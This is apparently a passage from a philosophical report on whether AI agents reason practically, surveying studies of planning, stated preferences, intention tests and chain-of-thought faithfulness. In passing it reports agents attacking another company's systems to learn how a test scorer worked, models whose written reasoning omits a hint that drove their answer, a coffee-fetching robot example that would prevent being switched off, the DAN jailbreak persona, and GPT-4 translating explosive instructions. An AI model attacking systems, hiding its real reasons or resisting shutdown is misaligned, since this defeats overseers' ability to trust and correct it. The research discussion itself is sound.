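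There is reason to doubt that any real agent works from a booklet with a separate entry for each goal. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no memory could hold all the entries. A trained network that handles long and unfamiliar goals has to compress its policy, and the most compact way may be to store the facts about the environment and compute the rest. This makes planning likely in a very general agent but does not prove it. The theorem shows that the policy of a capable enough agent must contain information about consequences, and experiments that alter a particular network, as in the Sokoban work, can show whether the network uses that information.

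### Descriptions that depend on goals

This report has so far treated facts about consequences as separate from values. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, trace this division to Hume and argue that it may not fit how minds work. Reinforcement learning usually starts with a description of the possible states of the world and then assigns rewards to those states. Amir and colleagues propose that the descriptions and the values both arise from the agent's goal.

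Amir and colleagues draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Someone who is thirsty sees various objects as cups because she could drink from any of them, and Dharmakīrti thought the objects had no deeper similarity. Amir and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical theory. In their theory, a goal is a ranking of the patterns of experience an agent might have, and patterns that rank equally belong to the same "telic state". If a woman only wants to get to the park, every route there counts as the same. If she also wants coffee, the routes divide into those that pass her favourite café and those that don't. The new desire changes how she describes her options as well as how she rates them.

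Attention and memory plausibly select, to some extent, what matters to the current task. A person notices the traffic signal when crossing the road, and which cabs are free when hailing a taxi. MuZero is an artificial example, since its model needs to keep only information relevant to reward and to choosing moves.

But the theory still needs the consequence premise. To tell which routes pass the café, the woman has to know where the café is, and she knew that before she wanted coffee. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, which predicts what it will observe, and they do not address how it acquires that model. The goal determines how the agent groups those predictions.

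Animal experiments also count against a stronger version, that an agent represents only the distinctions its present goal requires. Adams and Dickinson's rats were hungry during training, and either food would have relieved their hunger. If the rats had grouped the two foods together, making one food sickening should have affected their pressing equally, whichever food they had pressed for. It did not, so they had evidently kept track of which food the lever gave before the difference mattered. This is useful because, as in Liljeholm's example of the two cages, an animal that remembers what each lever does can respond when it becomes thirsty.

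### Choosing ends and means together

A 2026 conference abstract, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, raises a different problem, about the order of practical reasoning. Aristotle's cloak-maker first concludes that he needs a cloak and then works back to the first thing he must get. In Michael Bratman's theory of planning, a person similarly deliberates about ends until she forms an intention, which settles the question of ends, and then turns to means.

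According to the abstract, model-based reinforcement learning does not divide the work in this way. Planning is defined there as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. Each simulation runs through a series of acts to an outcome, so the agent compares each series together with its outcome and selects its means and its end at the same time. The evidence comes from experiments in which people make a first choice that affects the probability of getting particular options next. Their first choices respond to those probabilities and to the rewards available at the second stage. The abstract also applies the idea to fine details, such as how to move one's arm when reaching for a drink.

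This is a reasonable correction to the cloak example. People often give up an end when they see what it would take. Someone who would like to eat at a restaurant across town may decide to cook when she remembers the trains have stopped, and it would be artificial to say she had settled on the restaurant first. Pollock's agent already works this way because it evaluates complete plans, including their side effects.

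Combining value and consequence in one calculation does not make them the same thing. The model-based agent at the lever multiplies 0.8 by 1 in a single step, but it stores the two numbers separately and can change either one. An agent can choose an end and a means together and still have a premise about each. The experiments described in the abstract depend on this separation, since the researchers can vary the probabilities and the rewards independently and see people respond to both.

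Bratman's view also explains why it is useful to settle on a plan, which simulation alone does not. A woman who decided in March to travel in June can arrange time off work without comparing every possible holiday again. AlphaZero manages without such commitments because it can search before every move, and because its opponent doesn't need to know its plans. The Sokoban network is more like the woman, since it carries a plan in its memory from one move to the next and revises it when a route turns out to be blocked. It learned to do this without being programmed to. Whether it is *committed* to its plans, or merely slow to replace them, would depend on how it responds when a slightly better route opens up halfway through.

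## Language-model agents and the reasons they give

A language-model agent usually writes its plan in words, whereas researchers could read the Sokoban network's plan only by training probes on its memory. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, had to build two towers of roughly equal height from blocks that it could measure only imprecisely. The model wrote this goal, added that it first needed to know the heights, and measured each block once. It then wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would go ahead for now, and it built a poor pair of towers.

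The model writes that it has a goal and names an act that would serve it, but then does something else. This reads like practical reasoning that ended in weakness of will. Whether the model reasoned at all depends on how the text relates to what it did.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. An agent is a language model running in a loop. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, such as one to measure a block, another program carries it out and adds the result to the text. Everything the model writes therefore becomes input to what it does next.

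The text in which an agent gives its reasons could be the inference itself, just as long multiplication on paper is the multiplication and not a description of one done elsewhere. It could be a report, accurate or not, of a computation inside the network. Or it could be neither, if the model writes these words only because people in similar situations write them.

### Whose reasons they are

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does what it should do, given those beliefs and desires. On this view, a form of interpretationism, an agent's written reasons are more behaviour, which an interpreter has to make sense of together with everything else the agent does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took this approach in 2025 to the question of what ChatGPT wants. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models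 doing*, similarly replaces the question of whether a chatbot understands what it says with the more tractable question of whether it converses for reasons, as people do when they ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know the answer.

Investigators already attribute motives to agents in this way. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, reported on a group of OpenAI's agents that had attacked another company's systems during a test. METR concluded from transcripts that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Either motive could explain an attack, so investigators have to judge which one better explains the rest of what the agents did and wrote.

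However, behaviour can mislead an interpreter. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. An agent with quite different goals may also behave well when doing so serves those goals.

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, rejects the whole approach. According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal 2026), she argued at a symposium in May 2026 that language models reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, however much their behaviour resembles that of agents who do. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) also argue that outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind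 them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, Gemini's sentence about measuring the blocks again meant nothing and so was not a premise.

That seems too strong, since the text could have a meaning that it did not get from the model. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) shows how even a new sentence might inherit its meaning from the human writing a model is trained on. But a sentence can be meaningful without being anyone's reason. A library, for example, contains many arguments for taking exercise but does not draw conclusions from them.

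Murray Shanahan proposes that a chatbot plays a character. In 2023, he and two colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" normally has one in mind. When a model plays, regenerating its final answer may produce a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The character has thought of an object, but nothing in the model need have determined which one. If a model writes "I want to get this right", the wish may likewise belong to the character, just as Hamlet's reasons for delaying his revenge belong to Hamlet and not to the actor.

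Researchers can test the character view. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a model that developers rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Its chain of thought then more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona that users invented to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. To find out whether a character is responsible for a behaviour, researchers could tell a copy of the model without this training to act as that character and see whether it behaves the same way. They could also remove the internal feature they associate with the character and see whether the behaviour stops.

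Even if the character a language model plays is responsible for an action, the character's reasons still matter because the action is real. An actor who plays a poisoner does not poison anyone, but an agent that deletes a file while playing a tidy assistant really does delete it, and explaining the deletion requires looking at the character's reasons.

Realists about inner states want to know what happens inside the network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. They survey the main philosophical theories of representation, including theories like Millikan's, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. If they are right, some of a model's internal states could be premises in its reasoning, whatever it writes. On this realist view, an agent's written reasons can be false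 because there are internal states for them to misreport.

### Preferences on paper

The best-known evidence that language models value anything comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They took 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, because answers vary.

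They then looked for numbers that would fit the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have utilities 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

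Numbers like these fit only if the model's preferences are mostly free of cycles. In a cycle, a model prefers the parrot to a car, the car to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cycles. Larger models were also more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

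The method can hide some instability. If a model always chooses whichever option comes first, its choices across the two orders cancel out, and the method records indifference rather than confusion. But this cannot explain the decisiveness of the larger models, and their preferences do seem orderly.

It is less clear what a model's ranking of outcomes reflects. A well-read person could rank 500 outcomes as most people would without caring about any of them, and her ranking would also be coherent. Schulz and Scheuber found the same problem in research that describes language models as anxious or depressed. In one study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The models predicted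 both the rise and the fall, and the approximate size of each. The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or was continuing the text as human writing would lead one to expect. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, and none of those that used a model trained on text had ruled out this second explanation with a test.

### Whether the preferences move anything

A value premise is supposed to contribute to action. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, using policies and numbers of lives saved across countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices.

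They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Half the prompts used an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and half used one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two entries was better, without knowing what the sponsor had offered. The researchers made 8,400 such comparisons.

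Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models *could* do better or worse work. The table leaves out ties, so 50 per cent means the change made no difference.

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted as winning | Win rate (%) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | Appeal for effort | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
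| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" writer | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

Offering preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task, and did no better than offering nothing. An appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models were not already doing their best.

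This is strong evidence against reading the stated preferences as ends that the models pursue. A person who cared which country's citizens survived, and who thought a better essay might save them, would try harder. The models wrote *worse* when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so they were not ignoring the sponsor, as they might have if they did not believe in it. They may have wanted the harmful cause to fail, or the mention of something harmful may have disrupted their writing without their connecting the essay's quality to the funding. The result fits either explanation, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

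The character view can easily explain the third row. A model that plays a world-class essayist should write better than one that plays a skilled essayist, and neither character particularly cares about the sponsor's cause.

Models sometimes act in line with the values they state. In a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Agents may also describe their current goal more accurately than their general preferences. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of an investment portfolio, and exposed them to a competing one, such as making a profit. It then compared the goal the agents named with how far their decisions had departed from the original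 instruction. The two were highly correlated, though GPT-4o named a changed goal less often than other models. The agents could see their own recent trades, so they may have inferred their goal from those trades, as an observer would.

Some researchers instead look for value inside the network. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examines a direction in a small model's internal activity that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. After the model trained in a maze, this direction was more closely connected with value and behaviour. But swapping the sentence that announced an outcome still reversed 70 per cent of the difference between good and bad. The signal evidently depended a good deal on how the text described the outcome, not just on the outcome itself.

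*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment in which a model explores an unfamiliar maze and the text never mentions success or failure. Instead, each time the model moves, the experimenters would push its internal activity in a direction associated with good or bad outcomes: strongly towards good when it reaches gold, strongly towards bad when it reaches mould, and slightly towards bad on an ordinary tile. If the push works as a record of reward, the model should come to seek gold and avoid mould over the course of the conversation. This design is closer to an animal experiment than a questionnaire is, because the model would have to learn which tiles were worth reaching from what happened to it.

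### How hard an agent tries

Everitt and colleagues measured something closer to pursuit. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. (This is not what psychologists mean by goal-directed action. An agent that worked hard out of habit could get a perfect score.) The measure compares an agent's results with what it could have achieved:

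goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random)

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give an average height of 15 centimetres, the agent's towers average 16, and full use of its ability would give 17. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. An agent that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

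The third number is the hardest to get. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by giving the model each part of the task separately. For the tower, they asked the model only to find a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most of the others fell clearly short on at least some tasks. The models ranked in much the same order from task to task, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped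 a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

Gemini's single measurement of each block was therefore part of a wider pattern. Everitt and colleagues note, however, that they tested only the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If the model has such other aims, measuring each block once looks less like weakness of will. A person who stops measuring because she wants to go home, for example, has not necessarily acted against her judgment.

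Arghal and colleagues looked more directly at whether an agent's actions depend on their consequences. Their agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, and had to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. In another version the door was gone but the key remained. The agent picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

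So in most runs the agent treated the key as worth fetching only when it opened something. The remaining runs suggest that the key attracted it anyway, perhaps because keys in games and stories are usually there to be collected. In a third version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, but this is less clearly a mistake, because collecting it did not make the route longer.

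### What the text leaves out

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, presents evidence that language models plan inside the network. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit", and the line it then wrote ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

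As in the Sokoban experiment, changing the plan changed what the network did. The planned word also shaped the words before it, much as an end determines the means to it. The finished couplet does not show that the model chose the last word first. This kind of planning can therefore happen without any written reasoning, and the lack of a written plan is not evidence that a model has no plan.

Arghal and colleagues found something similar in the agent on the grid. They trained probes on its internal activity before and after it wrote its reasoning. Beforehand, the probes recovered a rough map, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and plans several steps long. Afterward, the activity carried less information about the surroundings and more about the next move, and the model gave its chosen move a probability close to 1. Writing the reasoning therefore seems to be part of the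 inference, narrowing a partly formed plan to a single act. But probes alone can't show that an agent uses the information they recover, so the early plans could be a by-product.

Even if a model's written reasoning contributes to its action, it may omit a factor that changed the outcome. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led the model to change its answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

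The other chains of thought were unfaithful because they gave reasons for the answer but left out one that had produced it. People do this too, for instance when someone picks a restaurant because of an advertisement but says it was for the menu. But the experiment doesn't show that the text had no effect. A model could use the hint to pick an answer and still need the text to reach it. The text is also more likely to matter when a task is too long for the network to complete without writing out steps, just as most people can add 7 and 5 without paper but not multiply two six-digit numbers. The models in this study are from early 2025, and the percentages may not hold for later ones.

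Because written reasons are uncertain evidence, some researchers leave them out of the score. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), the model chooses one of six action codes. The experimenters change something in the situation and decide in advance which code should follow from the change, without showing the model the expected code. They score only the code it chooses. In all seven datasets, an agent with a structured state followed the changes better than a highly random control. If the two were equally good, the agent would do better in all seven by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. An experiment like this can show that an action depends on a premise, but not that the agent's explanation mentions the right premise.

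A reasoner can agree that a conclusion follows and still not draw it, as Carroll's Tortoise did. A model can likewise state in its chain of thought that the premises support the conclusion, which seems to be what the taking condition requires, without drawing the conclusion. Gemini, for example, wrote that it should take more measurements and then took none.

### Acting although the outcome is guaranteed

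Anscombe identified a person's intention by asking what the act was for. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that can be tested without asking the agent anything. An agent intended to cause an outcome *o* by doing *a* if guaranteeing that some other act *a*′ would also cause *o* would make *a*′ at least as good for the agent:

value of *a* ≤ value of *a*′ with *o* guaranteed

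Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

The definition becomes more complicated when someone acts for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives money to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If one benefit were guaranteed even if she didn't give, keeping her money would be worth only 2, and she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 4, and she would not. No single benefit passes the test, but any pair does. Ward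 and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and has no unnecessary members. By this definition, Alice intends all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive.

The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to operate the machine and to prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. If a man on his way to murder his uncle is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle, he does not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he doesn't know who it is. The definition therefore handles one form of deviant causation, though it relies on the man's ignorance and not on how the movement came about.

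Nobody can inspect an AI system's beliefs and values directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this gives the same answers as the original definition for an agent that acts optimally however its environment changes, and that changes its behaviour only to gain something. They apply the test to programs that learned CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one program, it still ran to the far right, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin and stopped.

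The examples with GPT-4 work in the same way. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help. When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

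The test resembles the contingency experiments on rats, with the ambulance already on its way in place of the free food. Passing suggests that the agent has a consequence premise and pursues the outcome, but the test doesn't vary how much the outcome is worth.

Ward and colleagues also report a case where the test gives the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions *in order to* teach him how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions' purpose until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognized their purpose from the start, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

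Experimenters could tell these explanations apart more easily in an animal, because they can give a rat free food without using words. A language model learns about its situation mainly through text, so a sentence that guarantees an outcome can also remind the model of a rule, change which goal it pursues or suggest what kind of conversation this is. One remedy is to guarantee the same outcome in many different wordings, and to add control sentences that mention the outcome without guaranteeing it.

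### A devaluation test for an agent

Testing the value premise requires a devaluation experiment, and Schulz and Scheuber describe how to run one on a language-model agent. They are interested in compulsive behaviour in people, but their design would also test whether an agent's acts depend on a revisable value.

Experimenters could use rewards to train an agent to call one tool for blue tokens and another for green tokens. They would train one copy briefly and another for much longer. Then, in a separate phase without the tools, they would make blue tokens worthless, either silently, by no longer rewarding them, or by telling the agent. Finally, they would give the tools back and record which one each copy calls, without showing it any results.

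Telling the agent that the tokens are worthless is easier, but it turns the test into one of reading comprehension. Most language models could work out that there is no point in calling a tool that earns worthless tokens, even if they had never used the tool. On the view that separate representations are enough, an agent that read this and acted on it might well have made a practical inference. But its response would not show that the behaviour it had *learned* depended on what the tokens were worth. The version in which the agent is not told is closer to what Adams and Dickinson did with rats.

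Schulz and Scheuber recommend a control that no animal experiment could include, which they call a told copy. This is a copy of the original model that reads a description of the training instead of undergoing it. If the told copy makes the same choices as the trained agent, a description alone is enough to produce the result.

If the agent keeps calling for blue tokens, it may have a strong habit, or it may never have properly learned which tool earns which token. De Wit and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in people. Researchers can try to resolve it in a machine by interfering with the network.

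| Test | Habit too strong | Poor knowledge of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it keeps calling for worthless tokens | Only after long training | After brief and long training alike |
| Whether it can match tools to tokens | Yes | Not reliably |
| After researchers silence the path from cue to response | It stops | It carries on |

The last row is the most informative. Human writing describes how habits grow with repetition, so a model could reproduce that pattern from what it has read. Silencing a path inside the network changes nothing in the text the agent receives, so the agent could not use any description to work out how to respond. However, the researchers would need to find separate parts of the network for habits and for knowledge of outcomes, which may not exist.

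Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a language-model agent. The nearest result comes from an earlier experiment in which Schulz and Scheuber trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all sixteen pairs, the copy with control later learned a new task faster. Something in the copies had tracked whether their actions affected their rewards, although no text included this information. Schulz and Scheuber did not test a copy that was told whether its actions mattered, and they consider the result open to other explanations.

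### Ends that come from an instruction

Even an agent that passed every test would usually be pursuing a goal that someone else had given it. Several speakers at the symposium that Facal describes thought this disqualified it. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own ends, whereas AI systems pursue ends that people assign them. Marion Korosec-Serfaty relied on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have their own source of purpose, and artefacts, which get their purpose from whoever makes or uses them. Xabier Barandiaran required that outcomes matter *to* the agent, as they do to an organism that has to keep itself alive.

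Jeff Sebo warned against setting a stricter standard for machines than for people, whose ends also come from biology and upbringing. This is a good reply to the argument from origins, since a nurse's end can be her own even if she went into nursing because her mother told her to. Sebo's point doesn't answer Barandiaran, because the nurse cares whether her patients recover, while an agent that stacks blocks may not care about anything.

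Small's reply to Anscombe about the messenger offers a more practical criterion, which is that a subordinate's own aim shows when his instructions turn out to be inadequate. This happens constantly to language-model agents, and they can then fall back on a trained disposition, usually to be helpful and avoid harm. GPT-4 told to elicit the word "banana" might then be like an employee who has no interest in bananas but wants to do as he is asked. The instruction supplies a subordinate end, and the trained disposition explains why the agent adopts it.

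The difference is also physical. An instruction is in the text of a conversation and is gone when a new one begins, while a trained disposition is in the network's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and persists across conversations. If an agent has any end of its *own*, that end should also persist, and it should be able to lead the agent to refuse an instruction. Refusing would partly meet Korsgaard's requirement that an agent treat a goal as something it might reject.

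Mazeika and colleagues found that models' stated preferences keep much the same ranking across separate conversations. But Zhou and Ackerman found that these preferences do not make a model work harder, whereas a sentence in the prompt asking for effort does. So these agents act most reliably on the goals people have just given them, and hardly at all on the preferences that have a better claim to be their own.

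Avoiding harm is the best candidate for an exception. It comes from training, it can override an instruction, and it seems to affect how well a model writes for a sponsor with a harmful cause. The C-4 case leaves room for doubt even here. If GPT-4 had been trying to keep people safe from explosives, one would expect it to pay attention to what the French instructions were for, but it refused only after the user had named the explosive.
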